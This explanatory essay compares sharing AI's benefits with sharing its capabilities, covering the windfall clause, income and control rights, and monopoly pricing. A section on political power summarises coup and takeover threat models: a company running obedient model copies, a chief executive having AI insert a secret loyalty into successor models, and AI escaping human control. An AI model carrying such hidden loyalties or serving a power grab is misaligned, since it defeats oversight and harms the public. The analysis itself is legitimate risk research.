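# Sharing the benefits of advanced AI instead of its capabilities

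## What can be shared and what the developer keeps

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means passing on what an AI system produces, such as money, services or discoveries, while the company that built the system keeps the system itself. Capability sharing means giving others the system, or the means to run and change it without the company's consent. The difference matters most for frontier developers, the few companies whose AI models are the most capable so far or close to it. One of them might develop far more capable AI than the others. It would then have exclusive control, meaning that it alone would decide how to use the most capable AI, who else may use it and what to build next.

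The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of sharing the gains an influential early form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His common good principle holds that people should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals (reproduced in the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*). He wanted the principle in place early, while nobody yet knew who stood to gain most. Later, he, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argued that everyone should get a share of the reward because advanced AI exposes everyone to risk, whether they agree to it or not (summarised in the forum post *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*). In 2019 and 2020, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues turned the principle into a proposed contract, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), under which a company commits in advance to give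 away part of its profits if they become extremely large. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to hold shares and other assets on behalf of citizens in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, and Anthropic pledged some of its own shares in *Investing in the public benefit*.

In this line of work, control of the technology was mostly a separate question, sometimes explicitly. In a 2019 talk on the windfall clause, O'Keefe told a questioner that the project concerned the benefits of AI and did not address who should control artificial general intelligence, though he thought that question well worth pursuing. OpenAI argued for keeping benefits and control separate. In passages that Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company says that some systems may have to stay under control for safety, and that people's participation in the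 AI economy should depend on useful, affordable AI and not on access to the most powerful models.

A developer that shares benefits but not capabilities could in principle give away trillions of dollars and keep every power it had before. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, would permanently end the developer's control over that model, even if it paid nobody anything. The size of the gift is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a monopoly. It is better to judge a sharing plan by what the developer and others can each do afterward.

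### What a frontier developer holds

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Whoever has the weights and enough computers can run the model, retrain it for new purposes, remove its safeguards or give a copy to someone else. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, cites estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have since exceeded both figures.

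Dennis and colleagues list the resources needed to produce new model weights as computing power, technical staff, data, and information about training methods. A developer needs computing power both to train a model and to run it, and a model that gets more computing time per question tends to do better at mathematics and general reasoning. These resources also depend on each other. A government gains little from chips if it has no engineers to use them, and published training methods do not help a laboratory that lacks the chips and data to apply them.

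A developer also holds models that it has not released. It may use a new model internally for months while testing it, and it may never sell the strongest version. Internal models are easy to overlook in a sharing plan because customers never see them, but they are also a means of production. For example, a developer can use them to generate synthetic data for training other AI systems. Making good synthetic data in quantity requires a powerful model, so, as Dennis and colleagues point out, developers that are already ahead may get better data for the next round. A plan to give the public access to a company's products does not cover internal models unless the drafters name them.

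Most people use these models through service access. A customer types a request into an application, or the customer's software sends one through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate with each other. The developer's computers run the model and return only the answer, so the weights stay with the developer. The developer also sets the price, caps the number of requests, decides which requests the model refuses, and can change or withdraw the service. In January 2025, for example, Google offered free use of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model through an API, with a limit of 50 requests a day.

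The developer cannot cut off access for someone who has downloaded the weights. A licence may forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the user and go to court. The user has to pay for the computers that run the model, which can be expensive for a large model.

### A ladder of things shared

Five things that a developer might share can be put in a rough order, by how much of its control goes with them.

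1. Money. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. Recipients can spend what they get on anything, including AI. They gain no power over what Anthropic builds.

2. Finished results. The developer runs the model itself and hands over what comes out, perhaps a drug candidate or a warning. Space safety offers a working example from outside AI: the United States shares its space surveillance data with other governments, China among them, to prevent satellite collisions. The other governments can steer their satellites out of the way, but they do not get to point the American sensors. An AI developer could do something similar by running its model over public health data and sending out alerts about new outbreaks.

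3. Service access. A billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). They choose their own questions, which the recipient of a finished result cannot do, but they ask them on OpenAI's terms.

4. The model itself. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in all. They can adapt these models to a local language or a local industry without asking Meta, and Meta cannot call the copies back. The Indian government has made open models a core part of its plan for home-grown AI applications.

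5. A say in decisions. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board of directors. The trustees get no copy of the model and no part of the earnings.

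The order of the top two rungs, publishing the weights and giving outsiders a say in decisions, is debatable. Publishing the weights lets many others hold the model. Giving outsiders a say leaves the developer as the only holder but changes who directs it, which could matter more or less than publishing the weights, depending on how much say outsiders get and whether they use it. Sharing money, finished results or access to a service counts as benefit sharing, because the developer keeps the system. Handing over the model is capability sharing. Giving outsiders a say in decisions is neither, and is usually called power sharing.

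Service access is the hardest of the five to classify. As long as the terms hold, a hospital with cheap and generous access to a strong model can do nearly everything it could do with its own copy. It is worse off than it would be with a copy if the developer raises the price, retires the model or objects to what the hospital is doing.

### Income rights and control rights

Economists distinguish income rights from control rights. An income right is a claim on the money an asset earns. A control right is the power to decide how to use the asset, who may use it and what to build next. The same party often holds both, but they can be split between different parties.

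The standard account of control comes from Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They start from the fact that contracts are incomplete. Two parties can specify some rights, but listing what should happen in every possible situation would cost far too much, so somebody has to decide the cases the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart call this power the residual right of control, and they define ownership as holding it. Their simplest illustration is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If news arrives that would make a second print run profitable, and the contract doesn't provide for one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

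A firm can pay people by the piece or by salary, whoever owns the machines. Grossman and Hart give the example of insurance agents, who may work on commission whether the insurance company or the agent owns the list of clients. An agent who owns the list can move clients to a rival insurer, and the company cannot offer them a new product without the agent's permission. Both arrangements are common. In the American figures they cite, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance and about 12% for life insurance.

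Suppose the printer signs over 30% of the press's yearly profit to the local school. If the press makes a profit of $100,000 one year, the school receives $30,000. The school holds a valuable income right, but the printer still decides whether to print a textbook, whether to turn away a pamphlet the school finds offensive, and whether to sell the press.

A plan that shares only money can fail even when nobody breaks the contract. Next year the printer may choose to print at cost for his brother's company. The press then earns no profit, so the school's 30% share is worth nothing. Outside investors face the same danger, according to Grossman and Hart, because a manager who keeps control may divert the returns to himself through choices that no contract covers. Investors who expect this withhold their money, and the manager may have to give up some control to persuade them. Income rights are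 thus separable from control rights but not fully independent of them. The problem is probably worse for a frontier model than for a printing press, because nobody can list all the model's future uses when the parties sign, and the developer controls whatever the contract leaves out.

Company law already allows voting power to be separated almost completely from economic rights. Under the share structure in its filing, Anthropic will issue a single share to a company that its founders set up. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no claim on earnings. Another class of shares, held mainly by business partners, has the same economic rights as ordinary stock but no votes, with narrow legal exceptions.

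### The three-category classification

Dennis and colleagues instead sort the options by stage of production. A sharing scheme can pass on the resources that go into AI development, access to the finished systems, or the financial proceeds. (*Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* describes the same classification but calls the last category "financial benefits.") They use "benefit sharing" for all three, which is broader than the sense used here because it includes open models and even the means of building new ones. Each category covers more than one rung of the ladder.

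| Category | Form | Place on the ladder | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial proceeds | Cash | Money | Not what it has paid; future payments depend on the promise |
| Financial proceeds | Company shares | Money, plus a say in decisions if the shares carry votes | Not easily, once outsiders own them |
| Access | Application or API | Service access | Yes, within the terms of service |
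| Access | Downloadable weights | The model itself | No |
| Development resources | Cloud computing | Close to service access | Yes |
| Development resources | Chips, trained staff, training methods | Beyond the model itself | No, or only in part |

The access category is the most likely to mislead because it includes both applications and downloadable model weights. Grouping them makes sense if the aim is to get AI to more people at lower cost, since both do that, but it makes much less sense if the concern is control. A developer that promises "access to our most advanced AI" may mean an account it can close or a file it can never recover, and only the file would end its exclusive control over that model.

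Development resources also differ in how much control the provider keeps. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud computing that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed, though a recipient might well see this as a drawback. Chips in the recipient country, together with people who know how to use them, offer more than even the fullest access to existing models, because a country that has both, and the data, can train models that the original developer never had.

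Two rungs of the ladder, finished results and a say in decisions, have no category of their own in the report by Dennis and colleagues. Finished results come closest to the applications for health, farming and education that they discuss under access. They do not list a say in decisions among the things to share, but they do recommend, as one of their next steps, that poorer countries be represented wherever AI governance is decided. In a summary with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis judge that financial proceeds give recipients the most flexibility of the three categories but may not address concerns about self-determination and participation in AI development. Money, the bottom rung, can satisfy a country that wants income, but a larger payment does not resolve a country's objection to depending on a foreign company's decisions.

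## Deciding which monopoly concerns the plan has to answer

Complaints about an AI monopoly can refer to at least five concerns: unequal income, high prices with too little supply, slower innovation by other companies, dependence on one supplier, and political or military power. A translator who fears losing her income needs something different from a government that fears depending on a foreign developer. Money can do a lot to reduce unequal income but almost nothing about political power, so the drafters of a sharing plan should decide early which of the five concerns it is meant to address.

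### Unequal income

The income concern is about wages as much as profits. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that she expects AI eventually to do most or all human work. People would then have no labour to sell, and the earnings would go to whoever owned the AI. Currently, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

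Cash addresses this concern best. The translator can pay her rent with it, but not with a free subscription, and a copy of the model would help her only if she had the computers to run it and a business to use it in.

A plan that draws on one developer's profits may pay out very little, because the profits may end up elsewhere. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build them. Only one of these futures gives frontier developers the high profits of a market with few sellers, while the companies that supply chips and computing do well in all four. Someone who cares mainly about income should therefore consider companies other than the developers. A public fund that depends on a monopolist's profits also has a conflict of interest, because it gains from weak competition.

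### High prices and too little supply

Suppose one developer sells yearly subscriptions to an AI service, and a hundred people each want one. The most eager buyer would pay nearly $100, the next a dollar less, and so on down to almost nothing. Demand is then P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of subscriptions sold. Each subscription costs the developer $20 in computing.

The developer makes the most profit by selling 40 subscriptions at $60, which earns it 40 × ($60 − $20) = $1,600. To sell a 41st, it would have to cut the price to $59. The new customer would bring in $39 above cost, but the other 40 would each pay $1 less, so profit would fall by $1. Raising the price to $61 and selling 39 would also lower profit by $1.

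Buyers gain as well. The keenest buyer pays $60 for a subscription worth nearly $100 to her, while the fortieth gains almost nothing. Together the 40 buyers gain ½ × 40 × 40 = $800, which economists call their surplus. Another 40 people value the subscription at more than the $20 it costs to supply but less than $60, so they go without, and ½ × 40 × 40 = $800 of potential value is lost. If many firms competed and the price fell to $20, 80 people would buy and their surplus would be ½ × 80 × 80 = $3,200.

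If the public takes half the developer's profit, it receives $800 and the price stays at $60, because the price that maximizes the total profit also maximizes the developer's half. At $50, for instance, the developer would sell 50 subscriptions and earn $1,500, of which it would keep $750 instead of $800. A levy that changes neither price nor quantity is called neutral. It raises money without making the shortage worse, but the 40 people who could not afford the service still cannot afford it.

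Raising the rate does not help them either. With a 100% levy, the public would have the $1,600 of profit and the buyers' $800, or $2,400, compared with $3,200 under competition. Even the $2,400 assumes that the developer keeps charging $60 when it no longer profits from doing so.

The missing $800 can only come from serving the people who were priced out. If the developer sells them 40 more subscriptions at the $20 cost, it loses nothing on those sales and still sells the original 40 at $60.

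| Arrangement | Subscriptions supplied | Buyers' surplus | Levy paid to the public | Developer keeps | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 | $800 | $0 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Monopoly, 50% levy | 40 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Monopoly, 100% levy | 40 | $800 | $1,600 | $0 | $800 |
| 50% levy and 40 more at cost | 80 | $1,600 | $800 | $800 | $0 |
| 100% levy and 40 more at cost | 80 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $0 | $0 |
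| Competition | 80 | $3,200 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the full levy and the extra supply, buyers and the public together get the same $3,200 as under competition. But the developer is still the only seller, so it sets next year's price and decides who qualifies for the cheap subscription.

The example leaves out the cost of inventing the service. Suppose the research cost $1,000. Competitors selling at $20 would never earn that back, so the service might not exist, and $3,200 is too generous a benchmark. A 50% levy on $1,600 would leave the developer $800, which is less than the research cost, and a developer that expected this would not have started. If it can deduct the research first, the levy takes half of the remaining $600, and the developer still comes out $300 ahead. The deduction also has to cover failed projects, because otherwise the developer bears all of its losses but keeps only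 half of its gains.

Supplying people at cost also works only if they cannot resell. Someone with a $20 subscription could resell it for $40 to a customer who would otherwise pay $60, and the developer would soon lose its full-price sales. A developer can police resale far more easily with accounts than with downloadable weights, but it then has to check who its users are and how they use the service.

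Real levies are seldom neutral. A company can avoid a levy on profit by reporting the profit in another country or spending it on salaries. Revenue is harder to hide, but a levy on revenue raises the price. If half of every sale went to the public, the developer would need $40 of revenue to cover each $20 of cost, so it would charge $70 and sell 30 subscriptions. The public would collect $1,050, the buyers' surplus would fall to $450, and the lost value would rise from $800 to $1,250.

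AI buyers do not clearly have a monopoly price problem today. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, roughly halving each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models generate far more text as they reason. A buyer who is content with last year's level of ability therefore gets a bargain, but one who needs the newest models to finish a job may not.

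Prices can also fall under a monopoly. If the unit cost in the example dropped from $20 to $10, the developer would cut its price only from $60 to $55 and keep the rest of the saving. The gap between price and cost is therefore more informative than the trend in prices. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that paying for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 isn't justified for many tasks. Some customers are evidently going without the best models, but the reason might be the cost of running them rather than a monopolist's markup.

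### Slower innovation and dependence

A start-up that sells contract-checking software may run it on a frontier developer's model. If the developer launches its own contract checker, it can give the start-up slower responses, tighter limits or a worse price than its own product gets. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses this in a formal economic model, in which a dominant provider can use access terms to shut out the companies that build on it without selling below cost. The economic model has a single dominant provider, but businesses could choose among three major ones in April 2026, so the paper is better evidence of what a monopolist could do than of what developers are doing now.

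A cash grant does not change the start-up's access terms. Service access helps more if the developer must offer outsiders the same terms it gives its own products. With its own copy of the model, the start-up would not need the developer's permission, though the copy would fall behind as newer models came out.

A plan that requires openness should also allow for how the developer may respond. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a developer that sets its licence fee and its degree of openness, a second company that adapts the model for users, and a rival developer that arrives later. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper, but it can also make the rival's model easier to use. A developer that expects this may open up less or change its fee. Xu and colleagues also find a case in which a small subsidy for the adapting company's use of the model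 can benefit both developers, the adapting company and consumers.

Dependence can be a problem even when the service is cheap and good. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that one or a few companies could control AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. People already use them to book restaurants and compare health insurance plans. If nearly everyone used the same agent, its developer could influence which restaurants and insurers got customers. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report with a similar warning, that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI firms for security capabilities.

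More generous access to AI services can deepen dependence, because schools and hospitals build their work around those services and a later cut-off then does more damage. Money helps if there is another supplier to buy from, and at present there is. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for about 66% of its activity in July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains.

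Holding a model's weights protects a country against losing that model, provided the country has somewhere to run it. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. A country outside those two might replace its dependence on a developer with dependence on a foreign cloud company.

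### From sole access to political power

A coup needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running, and any of them may refuse, resign or reveal the plan. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a small group could use AI in place of the people whose cooperation it now needs. The paper identifies sole access to the best AI as one of the main dangers.

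1. A developer automates its own research. Its AI systems help to build better ones, and a small lead over rivals grows into a large one.
2. Its leaders keep the strongest model inside the company, where few outsiders know what it can do.
3. They run a great many copies of it. Hadshar compares this to employing millions of very efficient people who work around the clock. The copies could plan strategy, break into computer networks, design weapons and produce propaganda, all of which would once have required many willing experts.
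4. If the leaders have trained the copies to obey them, they have nobody left to persuade. Employees who might have objected no longer do the work, so they cannot stop it by walking out.
5. Nobody outside has AI good enough to detect the plan or defend against it.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) imagines the police and armed forces having to rely on one company's AI for protection against that same AI.

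The group might not need weapons of its own. Hadshar describes a company whose chief executive has the AI insert a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which then pass it on to their successors. If the company has a big lead, the government and the military may have few other places to buy AI. The chief executive could later use the hidden loyalty to seize control of their systems, or just have those systems ignore certain orders. A head of state could do something similar openly by having the government's AI trained to obey him instead of the law.

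Paying the public does not stop any of this. Even if the developer in the subscription example gave the public its entire profit every year, it could still run as many copies of its AI as its computers allow. Monthly payments to soldiers' families would not make the soldiers harder to replace.

Payments could even make the change easier to accept. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, elections continue after nearly everyone has lost their job. Candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern without assuming that anyone plots to take power. It argues that institutions have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. A state funded by taxes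 on AI profits needs its citizens' work less, so it has less reason to listen to them.

Money matters somewhat. Hadshar expects AI to make it much easier to turn wealth into labour, since a rich owner can buy computing power to run more copies of a model. A large levy would leave the developer less to spend on chips, and some recipients might fund watchdogs or rival developers. Both effects could slow the developer's accumulation of power, but it would still control the leading model.

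Service access does little if it covers only the products a developer chooses to sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Cotra goes further, proposing that companies be required to sell access to any model they use internally. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with outside checks on both rules. Selling access to internal models would let outsiders use equally strong AI for defence, though it would still run on the developer's computers.

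Publishing the weights would end sole access to that model more completely, but it would also give attackers its capabilities. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each.

### Whether any developer is far enough ahead

Sceptics can accept every step of that argument and still doubt the outcome, because it requires a developer with a commanding lead and no developer has one now. In Mantell and Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, a bigger jump than the earlier trend implied. But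 later that month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) placed the two models together at the top of the index.

The leader also changes with the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Open-weight models are not very far behind either. Mantell and Stewart put the best of them about six or seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity tests.

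Measures of market concentration partly agree. The usual index is 10,000 for a monopoly, and *Artificial Intelligence* puts frontier developers at about 490 in 2025, roughly the score for 20 developers of equal size. But the index for developers grouped by country had reached about 5,539 by 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Neither number measures whether one model is much better than the others, so the test scores are more useful for judging power.

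The sceptics' other argument is that AI will be adopted slowly, since a plotter cannot replace soldiers and officials with AI that does their jobs badly. Epoch AI's tests on its own work support this argument. Mantell and Stewart describe how it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, and none reliably met its standards. The models did well on coding and data analysis but struggled with open-ended judgement. Hong later repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again, none reliably met the standards. But a research office's work is very different from an army's, and AI is already strong at some of the skills that would matter most in a coup, especially hacking.

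A company trying to seize power would also have to overcome its own government. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a forum writer called nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because the government can see such a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers are largely one person's gut estimates, but the reasoning is still useful to a drafter. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is an elected leader working with a leading AI company. A profit-sharing contract with the company would not address that risk, because the government would be helping to seize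 power.

The present rivalry may not last. Cotra agrees that the top companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, but she points out that a lead of a few months could come to matter much more. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a financial crash could also let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. And public test scores leave out the internal models that outsiders can't test, which matter most to the argument.

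Some forecasts leave little time for slow adoption to help. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development. He was speaking mostly about AI that escapes human control, but an AI that could overthrow a government by itself could probably also do so for its owner.

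On the public evidence, no developer has exclusive control of the most capable AI today. The power concern is therefore about a lead that could open quickly, perhaps inside a company without outsiders knowing. A plan to address it needs terms that are already in force when that happens, including access to internal models and outside checks on how the company uses them. The other four concerns don't require such a dramatic lead, and a payment or a cheap service is enough to address some of them.

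| Concern | Money | Services | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal income | Yes, if payments are large and reach the people who lose wages | Partly: they cut living costs but do not replace wages | Partly: it helps mainly those with computers and skills |
| High prices and too little supply | No: a levy on profit leaves price and quantity alone | Yes, if the developer supplies enough at cost | Yes, if several firms can afford to run it and compete |
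| Slower innovation by others | A little, through subsidies for using models | Partly, if outsiders get the same terms as the developer's own products | Largely, until newer models overtake it |
| Dependence on one supplier | Only where another supplier exists | No, and they may deepen it | Largely, for anyone with secure access to computing power |
| Political or military power | No, though a large levy may slow the build-up | Only if they include internal models and outsiders can check | Partly: it ends sole access to that model but also helps attackers |

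## Setting when a company pays and how much

A plan that addresses the income concern with money has to set when a company starts paying and how much it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues worked this out in the full version of their windfall clause proposal, published in 2020. Under it, a company signs while huge profits are still a remote possibility, and it owes substantial amounts only if its profits grow larger than any company has ever earned.

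They measure those profits against gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold could become outdated, because AI might make the economy several times larger, and a profit that looks enormous today would then be ordinary. They suggest a yearly profit of 1% of GWP, before income tax, as a rough threshold for a windfall.

Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The dollar figures in the table below are based on a world output of $126.3 trillion, the International Monetary Fund's projection for 2026 in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

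| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit in 2026 dollars | Rate owed on profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to enter the second band, while Apple's profit was about 0.06% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third band.

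A company that earns $100 billion in 2026 makes about 0.08% of GWP. It owes nothing and keeps the full $100 billion, before tax. A company that earns $3 trillion makes about 2.4% of GWP, and its bill comes in three parts:

- nothing on the first $126.3 billion
- 1% of the next $1,136.7 billion, or $11.4 billion
- 20% of the remaining $1,737 billion, or $347.4 billion

The company owes $358.8 billion in all, or 12% of its profit, and keeps $2.64 trillion before tax. Divided equally among everyone alive, the payment would be a little over $40 each.

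The drafters also have to say which measure of world output they mean. The IMF publishes a second figure, $222.8 trillion, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. With that figure every band moves up, and the $3 trillion company owes only $174.5 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues would have a body such as the World Bank supply the number, but that doesn't settle which figure to use if the body publishes both.

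The money goes to a distributor, an organisation that signs the contract with the company and passes the funds on. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open, but they want it to do a lot of good per dollar, answer for its decisions, and be acceptable to both the public and the companies. These aims can conflict, since a company may sign more readily if it gets some influence over the spending, but one purpose of the clause is to limit powerful companies' influence. They suggest the public might elect some of the distributor's decision-makers, or individuals might have the right to challenge its management in court. By default the money would go to people worldwide, whereas a tax would mostly benefit the country where the company is based. O'Keefe and colleagues would not spend all of it on equal cash payments, because the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes,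 such as malaria prevention, do more good for the same money.

### Why a company may sign, and what holds it to the promise

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of an American company can promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars without breaching their duty to act in the company's interests. They rely mainly on the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Courts there defer to directors' business judgement and have accepted gifts on the ground that they earn the company goodwill. A gift must be reasonable in size, and as a guide judges use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which O'Keefe and colleagues give as 10% of taxable income. In one case the two sides disagreed about whether a gift to a museum was 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the court allowed it either way.

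The $3 trillion company would be giving 12%. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and they compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at a fixed price. Earlier that year, investors had valued the company at $100 million. When he used the options in 2012 and 2013, he gained more than $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but the award was probably reasonable in 2005, when nobody knew what the options would be worth.

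They also estimate what signing would cost. Suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost at $649 million in 2019. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.)

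The estimate depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and far away. With a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the formula gives $170 billion. The legal argument also weakens as the windfall becomes likelier and closer, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach the directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. A 1% chance over four decades is hard to apply to a leading developer in 2026. The comparison with stock options is also imperfect, because options reward an employee for raising the share price, while a pledge has to compensate shareholders indirectly, through goodwill, easier hiring and a lower risk of punitive taxes or nationalisation.

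Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and possible nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

A company's signed promise can bind it in two ways. If the distributor gives something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's commitment, the two have an ordinary contract. If the distributor gives nothing, a court may still enforce the promise because others have relied on it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a promise to a charity is binding even without proof of reliance. But California and New York require actual reliance, so a distributor there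 would be wise to hire staff or sign up other companies because of the promise. The small payments in the 1% band also help, since a company that has made them for years cannot easily argue that it never meant to be bound.

A shareholder might sue later to stop the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a Delaware court to refuse, because stopping the payments would take away an innocent recipient's contractual rights.

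### A safer race for a shared prize

Sharing the winner's profits could also change how companies behave before anyone has won the AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing pledge to a 2016 model of that race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

1. Each company has a capability, meaning how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions.
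2. Each company chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows the work down, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
3. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its enmity.

Enmity measures how bad a company finds a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At 0, the company does not mind who wins. At 0.5, it finds a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, and at 1, just as bad.

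Suppose that two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up would cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win, because winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to it and losing is worth only 0.5. The leader therefore has to lower its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at 0.4. The runner-up would then have to drop to 0.2 to win, for a payoff of 0.2, and it gets the same 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing. With the leader's safety at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

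Now suppose that both companies have pledged half of any windfall to good causes. They value these causes less than their own profits, and Bova and colleagues call the difference donation enmity, measured on the same scale. If it is 0.3, both companies value the donated half of the prize at 0.7 of its full worth. A safe victory is then worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.85 to the winner. The loser gets (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.6, so losing is only 29% worse than winning, compared with 50% before. The leader can raise its safety to 0.2 ÷ 0.29, or about 0.68, which lowers the chance of disaster to 32%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.41. If the companies pledged about 68% instead of half, the risk would disappear.

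The illustrative schedule is much weaker than that. Under it, the $3 trillion company gives away 12% of its profit, and a 12% pledge in this example lowers the chance of disaster only from 60% to 56%. A windfall clause meant mainly for safety would need far higher rates than O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

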